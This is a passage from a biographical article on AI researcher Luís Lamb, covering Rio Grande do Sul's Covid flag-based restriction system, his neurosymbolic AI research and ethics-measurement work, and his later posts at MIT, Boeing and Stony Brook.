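By then the committee's best-known product, the "controlled distancing" system, was seven months old. The committee developed the method with the health department and dates it from 30 April 2020. Lamb may have influenced it through the Scientific Committee, but it already existed when he became coordinator.

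### How controlled distancing worked

The system gave each part of the state a coloured flag every week, and the colour determined which restrictions applied. The state's 30 health regions became 21 "Covid regions", each with at least one hospital that could take intensive care patients.

The Comitê de Dados do Governo do RS explained the calculation in September 2020. Each of 11 indicators received its own flag, worth 0 for yellow, 1 for orange, 2 for red and 3 for black. If indicator $i$ has weight $w_i$ and flag value $f_i$, and the weights add up to 10, the region's score is

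$$F = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i f_i,$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. The table works through an invented region.

| What the indicators compare | Number | Total weight | Flag in the example | Weight × flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions and patients, with a week earlier | 4 | 1.5 | red (2) | 3.0 |
| Active cases, with recovered ones | 1 | 1.0 | orange (1) | 1.0 |
| Admissions and projected deaths, with population | 2 | 2.5 | orange (1) | 2.5 |
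| Free intensive care beds, with those holding Covid patients | 2 | 2.5 | black (3) | 7.5 |
| Intensive care beds available for Covid, with a week earlier | 2 | 2.5 | orange (1) | 2.5 |

The last column adds up to 16.5, so the score is 1.65, which rounds to 2, and the region gets a red flag. If the hospitals opened enough beds to turn the last row yellow and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 14, the score to 1.4 and the flag to orange. A region could therefore get looser restrictions without any fall in infections. This makes sense if the aim is to stop hospitals from running out of beds, which accounts for half the weight, but the flag is then a poor guide to a person's chance of catching the virus.

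A region's flag also depended heavily on its neighbours. Only four indicators, with 39% of the weight, used the region's own figures. Another 36% of the weight came from figures for the larger health area around it, and 25% from statewide figures. This was reasonable, because patients go to hospitals in other towns, but a town with few cases could still get a red flag.

The Data Committee published the formula's provisional flags on Fridays. Municipalities and regional associations then had 36 hours to appeal, and the crisis cabinet made the final decision on Monday. The new flags took effect at the start of Tuesday. Non-essential street shops, for example, could work with half their staff under yellow or orange and a quarter under red, and had to close under black. A municipality with no Covid deaths or hospital admissions for 14 days could avoid the red-flag rules.

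### How well it worked

The committee reported that 90% of municipalities approved of the system, a figure from an August 2020 survey by FAMURS, the federation of the state's municipal associations. Only 33% simply agreed with the model, while 56% agreed but thought it could be better and 11% disagreed. The committee said it was continuously improving the model in dialogue with the municipalities. By early 2021, 20 regions were sharing in its management, up from 18 in September 2020.

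The committee also claimed that nobody in the state had died of Covid for lack of a hospital bed, and that the state had the fourth-lowest death rate in Brazil. It made both claims in September 2020, before Lamb took over. They are weak evidence that the flags worked, because the government was assessing its own policy, and because the virus reached the states at different times and their hospitals differed in quality. Isolating the effect of the flags would require comparing otherwise similar places with and without them.

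The weekly cycle was hard to keep to in Lamb's first months in charge. The flags that took effect on Tuesday 23 February 2021 were replaced that Saturday, three days early. In March the committee published a comparison of restrictions in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, and began a weekly report comparing the latest rise in hospital admissions with earlier ones.

### First in innovation

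According to ELLIIT's profile, Lamb's work earned the state a "#1 innovation ranking" in 2021–2022. SICT's later slides also put Rio Grande do Sul first in innovation in both years, citing the state competitiveness ranking of the Centro de Liderança Pública (CLP), a Brazilian public management organisation. The slides do not explain how CLP calculates the innovation score, so it is unclear from them how much one secretary could have changed it.

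If the score reflects research output, patents or the number of science parks, as such scores often do, most of the credit belongs to institutions much older than SICT. The state has 5.4% of Brazil's population but produces 11.5% of its scientific output, according to the government's own innovation plan. It also has 16 science and technology parks, 43 business incubators and 141 institutions of higher education, which could not all have been built between 2019 and 2021.

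The timing also makes it harder to credit the secretary with the ranking. The R$112.3 million plan began in the last quarter of 2021, too late to have much effect on that year's ranking, and its research networks and clusters would need years to produce patents or companies. Inova RS could have helped sooner if the score gave weight to start-ups or to cooperation between universities and companies. Even so, a secretary can't do enough in three years to have "earned" the ranking.

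### A part in AI policy

According to the same profile, Lamb shaped "national and regional AI policy" as secretary. The profile does not name a law, strategy or committee to which he contributed, and his part in national policy remains unconfirmed. A state secretary has no formal role in federal legislation, but Lamb was a well-known researcher who had spent two decades on AI, and he could easily have advised people who did have such a role.

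There is little evidence at the state level. SICT held events on AI in 2020 for the federal science ministry's month of science, but the ministry set the theme, and the discussions also covered smart cities, start-ups and the innovation bill. Lamb also gave talks on AI while in office.

The funding calls are better evidence because they show what the state chose to fund. The 2021 Inova RS call had separate themes for health, tourism, energy, agribusiness and the maritime economy, among others, but not for AI. The FAPERGS networks worked on biotechnology, cloud computing, advanced materials and the internet of things. AI projects could have qualified under broader headings such as information technology or smart cities, so Lamb's department may have funded some AI research, but as part of a general innovation policy rather than a dedicated AI policy.

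## Public positions on AI and work in the United States, 2020 to 2026

Lamb continued to argue publicly for neurosymbolic AI while he was Rio Grande do Sul's secretary for innovation. On 23 December 2020, he spoke at AI Debate 2, organised by Montréal AI. According to his home page, his remarks focused on neurosymbolic AI. The other speakers included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Lamb and Marcus discussed neurosymbolic models again on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 3 June 2021. In January 2022, his last month as secretary, Lamb gave a talk on the history of the field at an IBM workshop.

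His fullest statement from these years is *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), a paper that he and d'Avila Garcez finished in the same month as the debate and that *Artificial Intelligence Review* published in 2023. They argued that AI was about to enter a "3rd wave". *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) explains the numbering. The first wave, in the 1980s, relied on stored knowledge and was well-founded but inefficient. The second, from the 2010s, learned from data and was efficient but unsound. The third is supposed to combine their strengths.

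### What networks lack and what symbols add

The 2020 paper starts from three common complaints about deep learning. Deep networks are brittle, so a change to a picture that no person would notice can change the network's answer. They cannot explain their answers, and they need a great deal of data, computing power and energy.

The main technical argument is about extrapolation, which means handling cases unlike those in the training data. A network trained on numbers from 0 to 100 to return whatever number it receives might give roughly 57 for 57 but something quite wrong for a million, while the formula f(x) = x is exact for every number. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb therefore argue that once a network has learned something with a short description, it makes sense to extract that description and compute with it instead.

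They trace part of the difficulty to the words "all" and "some". A learner can establish that some swans are black from a single bird, but would have to see every swan to be certain that all swans are white. For a reasoning system, "some" is harder, because "all swans are white" applies to any swan, while "some swans are black" doesn't identify which ones. They propose that the network jump to a general conclusion after a reasonable number of examples and withdraw it if a black swan turns up. This is close to the logic of "birds normally fly" in Lamb's thesis, where a general statement can hold despite exceptions.

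The complete proposal is a cycle. A network learns from data, a program extracts rules from the network, and a symbolic system reasons with the rules. The results then constrain the network's further training.

One way to impose such constraints is a Logic Tensor Network, a method that Luciano Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016. It turns a logical rule into a penalty that training tries to reduce. Statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In one many-valued logic, if A has degree $a$ and B has degree $b$, then "if A then B" has degree

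$$\min(1,\ 1 - a + b).$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "penguin" and 0.2 for "cannot fly". The rule "if it is a penguin, it cannot fly" is then true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the penalty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the score for "penguin" or raising the score for "cannot fly". This tends to make the network follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will on a new photograph.

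In the 2000s Lamb and his co-authors built rules into neural networks. In the 2020 paper, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb still value that work as theory, but they concede that the best option in practice may be a hybrid in which a network and a separate symbolic system exchange results. They also acknowledge that nobody had represented full first-order logic inside a neural network.

They find support in Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Kahneman said at the 2020 AAAI conference that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. That is weak evidence about machines, because even if he is right about people, a machine might reason differently.

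### Why they tie trust to explanation

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that trust and safety require symbols because a person can check a symbolic system's steps, but can see only how activity spread through a network's neurons.

Discrimination is their most practical example. After the EU's data protection regulation came into force, many companies removed sex and race from their data as a precaution. But other variables, such as postcode, can stand in for the missing ones, so the network may still discriminate, and the company no longer has the data that would have shown it. Rules extracted from the network could reveal the pattern.

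They also doubt that keeping a "human in the loop" is enough. The system has to sort through more data than anyone could read, so the person sees only what it has selected. It becomes harder and harder for that person to overrule a recommendation based on far more data than they have seen.

An explanation helps only if it describes what the network does. The two therefore want researchers to measure fidelity, or how closely the extracted rules match the network's own behaviour. If a network decides 100 loan applications and the rule "refuse anyone on a low income" reproduces 70 of the decisions, the rule sounds plausible but leaves 30 unexplained. They criticise LIME, a popular tool for explaining individual decisions, because its fidelity can be very low.

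Rule extraction is the weakest part of the programme. The paper's first challenge for the next decade is to find an efficient and provably sound way to extract rules from very large networks. Extracting them layer by layer can compound errors. If the rules for each layer were 90% faithful and the errors were independent, the rules for ten layers together would be only about 35% faithful. The paper also concedes that a huge set of rules may be no easier to understand than a huge network, although the rules can still be used to explain a single decision.

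Even a perfect explanation would not make a system safe. A bank that learns why its software turns down women can fix it or leave it unchanged.

### Graph networks and the six types

Earlier in 2020, Lamb had applied the same ideas to the graph networks he was working on with his students. In *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing*, he, d'Avila Garcez, Marco Gori, Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Moshe Vardi surveyed the links between the two fields. They organised the survey around six types of system that the computer scientist Henry Kautz had proposed that February.

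| Type | How it combines the two | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an ordinary network with symbols as input and output | machine translation |
| 2 | a network that assists a symbolic problem solver | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 3 | a network and a symbolic system that exchange results | one recognises objects, the other answers questions about them |
| 4 | knowledge built into the training data or initial weights | Lamb's networks of the 2000s |
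| 5 | rules that act as penalties during training | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | full symbolic reasoning inside a network | a goal for research |

Lamb and his five co-authors classify graph networks as Type 1, but consider them a promising route to Type 6 when combined with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh some inputs more heavily than others. Graphs suit logic because the order of terms in a logical statement often doesn't matter. For example, "A or B or C or D or E" means the same in all 120 orders. A graph network adds up messages from neighbouring nodes, so it treats all 120 alike without learning to do so from examples.

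The survey lists some impressive applications, including a graph network that helped find a new antibiotic, halicin, by predicting which molecules would stop bacteria from growing. Lamb and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that combining graph networks with neural-symbolic methods offers a way to build explainable and robust AI. Most of their examples show that graph networks are accurate or flexible, not that people can understand their answers. The group's own travelling salesman network, for example, answered yes or no without producing a route.

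### Ethics, risk and regulation

Lamb's work on AI ethics has mostly been about measurement. Stanford's AI Index used Prates, Avelar and Lamb's (2018) count of ethics terms in its 2019 and 2021 editions, but a later study found serious faults in the method.

In *Measuring Ethics in AI with AI* (2021), Avelar, Audibert, Anderson Tavares and Lamb trained a program to recognise papers on ethics from their titles and abstracts. They argue that policymakers, journalists and the public need sound measurements to understand how AI is affecting society, and that AI systems should be subject to clear metrics for fairness and accountability.

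They started with 1,425 papers that the preprint server arXiv listed under both AI and "computers and society". They labelled 200 by hand, deciding by majority vote, and judged 54 to be about ethics. They used these labels to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One of the researchers then labelled another 300 papers, and the program's labels matched 83% of those. The team added labels for papers that the program had classified with low confidence and retrained it.

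Lamb and his colleagues tested the old keyword method on the papers labelled by hand. Lamb had helped to devise the method, and figures in an influential report were based on it. It performed poorly. It found only 45% of the papers about ethics, and 32% of the papers it picked out were about something else. Its keywords included "secure", so it counted titles such as "Secure program partitioning".

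The replacement wrongly classified a paper on controlling slag foam in electric furnaces as ethics, and because the data contained only four AAAI titles for 2000, that year's share came out at 25%. It also missed a paper on privacy-preserving face detection, because the training data contained too little about privacy. Such errors matter a great deal when counting something rare. If 20 papers in 1,000 are about ethics and the program wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about half of the papers it flags will be mistakes, even if it finds all 20.

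Lamb's broadest public statement on risk is *A Nova Eletricidade* ("The New Electricity"), a chapter he wrote with nine colleagues from UFRGS's Institute of Informatics (Bazzan, Tavares and colleagues, 2023). They compare AI with earlier technologies that brought new dangers, and argue that a car crashes or a wire short-circuits because something has gone wrong, while a system such as ChatGPT can produce false or harmful answers even when its code and hardware are working as intended.

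They overstate the contrast, since a badly designed car can be dangerous without any part failing. But they are right that finding every bug in the code would not be enough. Nobody wrote down what the network should output in each case, so there is no complete specification to test it against.

The ten authors are cautious and fairly general about regulation. For finance, they draw on the *Fintech Times* to call for rules on which information algorithms may use, liability for errors that is settled in advance, and decisions that people can trace. For traffic lights, they want any control system, whether or not it uses AI, to guarantee that the signals never break basic safety rules. This is a good case for symbolic methods, because a simple rule can prevent a network that learns when to change the lights from ever giving two crossing streets a green light at once.

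Bazzan and colleagues present neurosymbolic AI as a promising remedy for opacity and unpredictability. They don't endorse a particular law or propose a regulator, and neither does the 2021 study.

Lamb has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The closest he comes is in the 2020 paper, where he and d'Avila Garcez mention that Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had voiced concerns about AI's effect on humanity. They cite these concerns to argue for a better understanding of how AI works, but don't say whether they share them.

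### The objection from large models

The strongest objection to Lamb's position is that neural networks have since acquired much of the reasoning ability he and Garcez thought they lacked. Two of the questions their paper presents as suited to neurosymbolic AI illustrate this. The first is whether darkness outside would result in snowflakes falling or the moon becoming visible. The second is where the milk is after Daniel picks it up, takes it to the bedroom, puts it on the table and goes to the bathroom. Large language models now answer such questions easily without being given explicit rules.

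The paper also advised against single-block networks "with millions of parameters", arguing that the loss of modularity was too serious a drawback. AI companies later built far larger ones, which by 2026 were writing complex software and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. If scale and more training could produce these abilities, the claim that networks need a separate symbolic layer to reason looks wrong.

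Supporters of neurosymbolic AI can reply that many leading systems pair a neural network with a symbolic checker. In 2026, for example, AI systems wrote proofs of major mathematical results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The model proposes a proof, and Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean reports an error and the model tries again. Readers need to trust only Lean's small core program and the translation of the theorem into Lean, not the model. In Kautz's scheme, this is a Type 3 system.

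This is a good reply, but it supports only part of the original argument. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb expected networks to do the learning and symbolic systems to do most of the difficult reasoning. With Lean, the network does the creative work of finding the proof, and the symbolic system checks it. Checking a proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The method needs an exact standard of correctness, which exists for a theorem but not for medical advice or a summary of the news.

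Lamb has worked on such a pairing himself. His publications on dblp include UnitTenX, an October 2025 project with Yiannis Charalambous, Claudionor Coelho and Lucas Cordeiro that uses AI agents, supported by formal verification, to generate tests for old software. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has certain properties.

The argument about explanation has held up better than the one about reasoning. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* still gives lack of explainability as a main reason to want an alternative to today's systems. The abstract of a talk by Lamb at UC Santa Cruz makes a similar point about safety-critical uses, where people need to know what a system's outputs mean and why it produced them. It adds that several companies had recently announced products built on neurosymbolic methods. These announcements are evidence of commercial interest, but they don't show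 that the symbolic part makes the products work.

### MIT, Boeing and Seattle

After leaving office in January 2022, Lamb moved into business education and industry, but the dates are hard to establish. According to ELLIIT's profile, he has an MBA from the MIT Sloan Fellows program, which is for experienced managers. The date of the degree is unconfirmed, but the program normally takes about a year of full-time study in Massachusetts, so he probably took it after his term as secretary.

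He also worked at MIT Sloan's Legatum Center for Development and Entrepreneurship, where he organised and taught a course on building start-ups in fast-growing markets. ELLIIT calls his posts there "senior academic executive roles" but does not give their titles or dates.

At Boeing, according to the same profile, Lamb directed global AI and machine learning teams and co-wrote the company's first formal "AI Design Practice". The name suggests internal guidance for engineers designing systems that use AI. It could be his most direct contribution to AI safety, since aircraft makers have to show that their products are safe. But the text does not appear to be public, so it is unclear what it requires or how much of it he wrote.

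Creative Destruction Lab gives his Boeing title as "Senior Manager AI and ML", which is compatible with directing teams in several countries but more modest. His start date is unconfirmed. *A Nova Eletricidade* listed UFRGS as the affiliation of all ten authors in October 2023, so he may have joined Boeing after that or kept his university affiliation for academic work.

Creative Destruction Lab's profile of Lamb lists him in the manufacturing stream of its Seattle programme, which the University of Washington hosts. The profile was still online in April 2026 but gives no start date.

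### His present position

ELLIIT's page for a 2026 research visit to Halmstad University in Sweden lists him as "Full Professor" at Stony Brook University in New York in the heading, but as Special Advisor for AI Engagement at Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute in the text. The page describes his work at Boeing in the past tense, which suggests that he had left the company.

Stony Brook University's own pages do not confirm either title. The institute's staff list did not include him in January 2026, and the university's *Faculty Directory* had no entry matching him in May. He may have arrived later, or the institute may not list its advisers.

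The advisory post would fit the institute's plans. Lav Varshney, who became its director in autumn 2025, said in Stony Brook University's *Director Lav Varshney shares his vision for Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute* (2025) that he wanted to spread the use of AI across industry and society and to build partnerships with government and business. Lamb has worked in all of these settings, but the interview does not mention him.

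Other pages also give conflicting affiliations. UC Santa Cruz's event listing, whose date is unconfirmed, lists him as holding a chair in computer science and serving as vice president for research at the Catholic Institute of Technology. dblp lists his affiliations as Boeing and UFRGS. In March 2026 his UFRGS home page still listed him as a professor there, but the item marked as new was from 2023, so the page may be out of date. He could also be on leave from UFRGS while working abroad.

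Lamb's most likely current position is the advisory role at Stony Brook, because it is specific and comes from a 2026 biography that places his time at Boeing in the past. The full professorship is more doubtful, because it appears only in the heading and not in the biography itself, which lists his other senior posts.
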